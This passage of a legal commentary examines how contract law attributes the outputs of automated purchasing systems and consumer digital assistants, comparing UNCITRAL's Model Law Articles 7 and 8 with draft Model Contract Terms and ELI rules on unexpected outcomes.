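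She leaves open whether the developer, the supplier or the firm that delivers the report must hold the professional licence when a system does work that the law reserves for qualified people. She suggests that the answer should depend on attribution, so the licence holder would usually be the firm. That doesn't establish how much of the work the licence holder must do. An auditor who signs whatever the software produces has accepted the report as their own without giving the client a qualified person's judgment.

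### Contracts that require a human

What Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell calls an *intuitu homini* contract limits or bans the use of automated systems. The restriction can cover making the contract as well as performing it, and may apply to only one party or certain tasks. A magazine that commissions a column from a famous novelist wants that particular person to write it. If the magazine would instead accept any competent human writer but no machine, the contract is *intuitu homini*. She expects such contracts to be most common, and easiest to justify, in artistic and intellectual work.

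Under such a contract, a column written by software would be a breach even if it was as good as anything the writer could have produced. The non-discrimination rule would not help the writer, because the magazine's complaint is based on their agreement. The breach may be harder to prove, since the magazine would have to show that software wrote the column. A duty to disclose the use of AI, or to keep drafts, would make the ban easier to enforce.

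Disclosure of AI use is already spreading, even without a ban. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell describes law firms that tell clients when they use generative AI under supervision, and advertising agencies whose contracts either prohibit AI-generated content or require notice of it. She attributes these practices partly to worries about liability and warns that they can affect how firms compete.

Bans are more controversial when a trader imposes them on consumers who shop with digital assistants. A tentative principle from the European Law Institute's consumer project, which she helped to lead, would prevent traders from blocking these assistants or treating their users less favourably. But she accepts that traders may sometimes have good reason to keep automated systems out. Adapting a website for assistants costs money that small traders may not have, and bots can buy up tickets or hold several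 bookings open without completing any of them. She considers it an open question whether consumers should have a full right to use digital assistants.

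## Is a person bound by an output that nobody expected?

Suppose a buyer tells its purchasing system to order at most 1,000 units of a component, and the system orders 10,000. Under Article 7(3) of the Model Law, nobody may deny that the order is the buyer's "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected". The buyer may still avoid paying for 10,000 units, because Article 7(4) leaves the consequences of attribution to other rules of law. The buyer may have a defence of mistake or, in a state that has enacted Article 8, a defence under that article.

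UNCITRAL explains that attribution does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Many other rules of contract law do, and the drafters considered adding a provision to help courts apply those rules to automated systems. One suggestion was that courts infer what a party intended or knew from the design of its system and the circumstances in which it put the system into operation. They decided against this, mainly because national rules and the situations they cover vary so much, and left judges to identify the relevant factors. Article 7 therefore contains no rule on whose knowledge counts in a case like *Quoine*.

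### The optional rule in Article 8

Article 8 does contain a test of knowledge, which helps the buyer if the buyer could not reasonably have expected the order and the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The order is still attributed to the buyer, but the seller is "not entitled to rely on" it to claim that they have a contract. The same rule could prevent a party from enforcing a surprising term that a system put into a message.

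A court would consider what the buyer could reasonably have expected when the system placed the order, not just what it actually expected, given the kind of contract and transaction, the customs of the trade and the parties' earlier dealings. Information about how the system works may also be relevant, but UNCITRAL accepts that a user might not readily understand it. During the drafting, it was also said that an action is unexpected only if the party would have refused the contract, or wanted fundamentally different terms, had it known of the action from the outset. An order for 10,000 units could easily meet that standard, but an order for 1,050 probably would not.

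The seller's knowledge is often harder to establish. If the buyer has ordered between 800 and 1,000 units every month for two years, a reasonable seller would question an order for 10,000. If the buyer's orders have always varied widely, the seller has no reason to suspect anything and can hold the buyer to the order, even if the buyer did not expect it.

Article 8 applies when a programming error, a transmission error or an outsider's interference affects the output, and also when a learning system works as designed but still produces something unexpected. It is therefore wider than the mistake defence in Guiding Principle 3, and the buyer does not have to prove that it took care. However, Article 8 applies only if the seller had some reason for suspicion.

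The wording removes the seller's right to rely on the order but not the buyer's, so if the price of the component doubled before delivery, the buyer could apparently insist on receiving all 10,000 units.

Article 8 appears in square brackets because states may leave it out. UNCITRAL reports that the drafters thought existing law could deal with unexpected outputs, and that a separate rule might be harmful if it interfered with basic concepts of national law or established trade usages. The article also departs from UNCITRAL's usual practice of keeping the substantive law the same whatever medium the parties use. A state that enacted it might treat an excessive order placed by software differently from the same order placed by a clerk by mistake.

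The argument for including Article 8 was that some legal systems might need to supplement their existing rules. It would add little in a state whose law of mistake already considers what the other party should have known. It would make more difference in a state where only actual knowledge counts, or where a mistake defence fails if the software did what its designers intended.

### Three definitions of an unexpected outcome

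The parties can replace Article 8 with their own rule, because it applies only "unless otherwise agreed". Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner have drafted clauses for this purpose in the Model Contract Terms, which are still a working draft.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell describes defining "unexpected outcomes" as one of the most challenging parts of automated contracting, because there is no common understanding of the term. Broadly, it covers any action that results from a serious malfunction, a defect, third-party interference, a mistake of any kind or a departure from reasonable expectations. In its narrowest meaning, it covers only actions that the user could not reasonably expect because the system had learned, and that cannot be attributed to a defect, failure or mistake.

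If a corrupted stock file caused the order for 10,000 units, the order is unexpected only in the broad sense. If the system had learned from past shortages to place large orders, the order may also be unexpected in the narrow sense. The law of mistake handles cases of the narrow kind worst, because nothing in the system has broken.

The cause of the action is not decisive in any of the draft's three definitions. To see how they differ, suppose that the buyer and the seller have a framework contract (a standing agreement that governs their later orders) that allows their systems to trade up to 20,000 units at a time. The buyer has set its own system's limit at 1,000 units, but the seller has never seen that setting.

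- **Contract parameters (Option A).** An outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the parameters or purposes set by the contract. An order for 10,000 units is well within the limit of 20,000, so it is not unexpected.
- **Reasonable expectation (Option B).** An outcome is unexpected if it was not reasonable for the parties to expect it, given the nature of the system and its purposes under the contract. The limit of 20,000 suggests that both parties contemplated large orders. Two years of small orders might persuade a court otherwise, but the private setting should carry little weight.
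- **The user's settings (Option C).** An outcome is unexpected if it deviates from the parameters or objectives that the user set "in accordance with this contract". An order for ten times the buyer's limit appears to qualify.

Another clause, MCT1, complicates the last result. Each party must ensure that its system's settings "correspond to" the parameters in the contract, and warrants that it has done so. If this means the settings must be identical to the parameters, the buyer broke the contract by choosing 1,000 instead of 20,000, and can hardly claim to have set its limit in accordance with the contract. A more sensible reading is that the contract sets a maximum and each party may choose a lower limit. The drafters could remove the doubt by replacing "correspond to" with "stay within".

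The definition based on settings also does not protect a buyer who enters the wrong limit. If an employee types 10,000 instead of 1,000, the system still follows its settings. The definition also works only for users who can adjust the system, which may exclude traders on a platform that provides the same system to everyone.

### What if the buyer complains three weeks later?

The draft's attribution clause, MCT4, starts from the rule that each party bears the legal effects of what its system does. It then offers four options for unexpected outcomes, also labelled A to D. Options A, C and D rely on the definition in the contract, so a buyer that agreed to the contract-parameters definition would be bound under all three, even if it complained within the hour. Option B instead depends on what the party using the system could reasonably expect, given the system's purposes under the contract.

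The table is based on the assumptions that the parties chose the user's-settings definition, that the order also meets Option B's test, and that three weeks is too late to count as prompt.

| MCT4 | What releases the buyer | Result after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | The order meets the definition | Not bound; no notice needed |
| Option B | The buyer objects promptly, and both parties agree to release it | Bound unless the seller agrees |
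| Option C | The order meets the definition; the buyer must also give prompt notice | Unclear |
| Option D | The order meets the definition, and the buyer gives prompt notice | Bound |

Option A is hard on a seller that has already made or shipped the goods. It also has no procedure for keeping an unexpected order. If the buyer wanted the 10,000 units because prices had risen, the seller might argue that the order had no legal effect and refuse to deliver.

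Option B gives the buyer little more than a right to ask for release. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner explain in their commentary that the buyer must invite the seller to consider the objection, and is released if the seller agrees. The draft does not specify the effect of late notice here either, but a seller that wants to keep the sale can refuse the objection whether it is prompt or late.

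The silence matters most in Option C. The buyer "does not bear the legal effects" of an unexpected outcome, and must give prompt notice that it does not wish to be bound. It may instead accept the order, also by prompt notice. If three weeks pass without either notice, the seller could argue that the buyer is released only if it gave prompt notice. The buyer could reply that it was never bound, and at most owes compensation for failing to give notice in time. The buyer's reading seems slightly better, because Option D expressly removes the release if notice is late, which would be unnecessary if Option C already had that effect.

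Option D gives the clearest result, but the draft does not define "prompt", so the parties still have to decide what it means. Three weeks is plainly too long for an order of fresh fish but might be reasonable for a machine that takes six months to build. A fixed number of days would prevent the buyer from delaying an objection to see whether the market moved in its favour.

None of the four options depends on what the seller knew. Under Article 8, a seller with no reason to suspect a problem could rely on the order for 10,000 units. Under Option A with the user's-settings definition, the same seller loses the sale because of a limit it could not see. This reverses UNCITRAL's starting point that a business using an automated system bears the risk of its output. Two companies that both trade through software might accept that rule because either could benefit from it. A seller whose staff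 take orders by hand would do better to insist on the contract-parameters definition.

The draft is stricter with a party that uses a system the contract does not permit. In one version of MCT2, that party bears the effects of everything the system does and must compensate the other side for resulting losses. The parties can also add a sentence that prevents that party from relying on the exception for unexpected outcomes.

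### Can the 2022 and 2026 texts be reconciled?

Under Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's 2022 principles, the order would count as the buyer's, but the buyer could then prove an excusable mistake. Under Options A, C and D of the 2026 draft, an unexpected order can fall outside the attribution rule, so the buyer needs no excuse. Only Option B keeps the order attributed to the buyer until both parties decide otherwise.

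The 2026 draft is not necessarily evidence that she changed her mind. The 2022 paper proposes a rule for people who may have agreed nothing in advance, such as the job candidate and the company. The 2026 draft is joint work and offers a choice of clauses to businesses that negotiate beforehand, so its options do not show which one she prefers. But her own view had already become less strict by 2025, when she allowed, in an article she wrote alone, that a consumer's lack of control over a shopping assistant might count against attribution.

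Article 7(1) of the Model Law seems to offer a way to reconcile the texts, because it gives priority to any attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. UNCITRAL explains that the parties can set out this procedure in a framework contract or in platform rules that both have accepted, and that it can cover actions taken before a contract exists. On this view, Guiding Principle 3 is the default and MCT4 is a permitted departure from it.

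But agreeing that an order is nobody's action is different from agreeing whose action it is. UNCITRAL describes attribution as identifying the person behind an output, and that person cannot be the system itself. Under Option A, an unexpected order has no such person as between the two parties. Article 7(3) is a further difficulty because it prevents anyone from denying attribution solely because the output was unexpected and, unlike Article 8, does not contain the words "unless otherwise agreed". The guide adds that rules on attribution are not the place to settle claims about unexpected outcomes.

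A defender of MCT4 could reasonably answer that the parties' agreement is a ground as well as surprise. But the guide gives stronger support for letting parties agree on the consequences of the order while accepting that the buyer placed it. In its remarks on Article 8, UNCITRAL encourages parties to deal with unexpected outputs in their own agreements, and gives the example of trading platforms whose rules reverse erroneous transactions. Parties may therefore agree that the buyer will not have to pay.

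So the freedom to contract reconciles the results of the two texts better than it reconciles their reasoning. A small change to the draft's Option D would largely solve the problem by attributing the order to the buyer but barring the seller from relying on it if the buyer gives prompt notice. This would preserve the 2022 sequence and match Article 8.

The change would also have practical benefits. The 2022 sequence puts the burden of proof on the buyer. The draft does not allocate it, so a buyer under Option A might argue that the seller must first show that the order was within the buyer's settings. According to the draft's commentary, the clause cannot affect third parties. If the seller has assigned its right to payment to a bank, an agreement between the buyer and the seller may not settle for the bank whether there was ever an order.

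### Consumers' digital assistants

A consumer who uses a digital assistant rarely has a framework contract with the shop. Suppose she tells the assistant to spend no more than €100 on headphones and it buys a pair for €600. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) finds that EU consumer law offers little specific guidance on how to divide this risk between the consumer, the provider of the assistant and the trader. Busch, one of Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's co-reporters on ELI's 2025 rules for digital assistants, leaves open whether the rules on unauthorised payments or defective digital content would protect her.

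The 2025 rules start by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell notes a benefit of this, which is that the purchase counts as a consumer's purchase and consumer protection law applies to it. But some of that protection was designed for people using screens. Busch points out that an assistant that communicates directly with a shop's software never encounters the button that lets a consumer withdraw from an online contract. He raises the possibility of requiring an equivalent that software can use.

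According to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 22 of the rules limits attribution to the consumer if the assistant's behaviour deviates from reasonable expectations, for example through malfunction or overreach. Article 6 may prevent some of these disputes, because it requires suppliers of assistants either to build in a way for consumers to confirm or object to a transaction, or to let them opt out entirely.

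The exception makes the consumer rules look more like the 2026 options than the 2022 principles, because it also applies at the attribution stage. It also resembles the limits on an agent's authority in agency law. At the same webinar, Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned whether ELI's treatment of assistants as tools differed from agency theory. She also worried about fairness to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. The shop that sold the headphones, for example, may have had no way to know about the €100 limit.

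One answer is to make the assistant's supplier bear more of the loss, because it can test the assistant and spread the cost of failures across its customers, which neither the consumer nor the shop can do. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* include provisions on suppliers' liability to third parties. But Tang thought that some of these provisions might burden suppliers too heavily and discourage innovation, and Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that parts of the rules could be too rigid.

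The Model Contract Terms will not settle this soon, because their first phase covers contracts between businesses. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner accept that consumer versions would have to take account of the law on unfair terms. Option D shows why, since a company can assign someone to check its system's orders every morning, but a consumer might not notice an unwanted subscription until the first bank statement.

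Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell suggests that the present answer for consumers should perhaps be only "interim and transitory", to be discarded if machines come to deal with machines throughout the economy. This covers both attribution to the consumer and the consumer protection that follows from it. She adds that the law would then need to focus its protection on "technological asymmetries" and "digital vulnerabilities". A consumer with a powerful assistant might need less help than a small shop with a poor one. That would be a reason to reconsider whom the law protects, but she does not say who would be the buyer of the headphones if the consumer were not.
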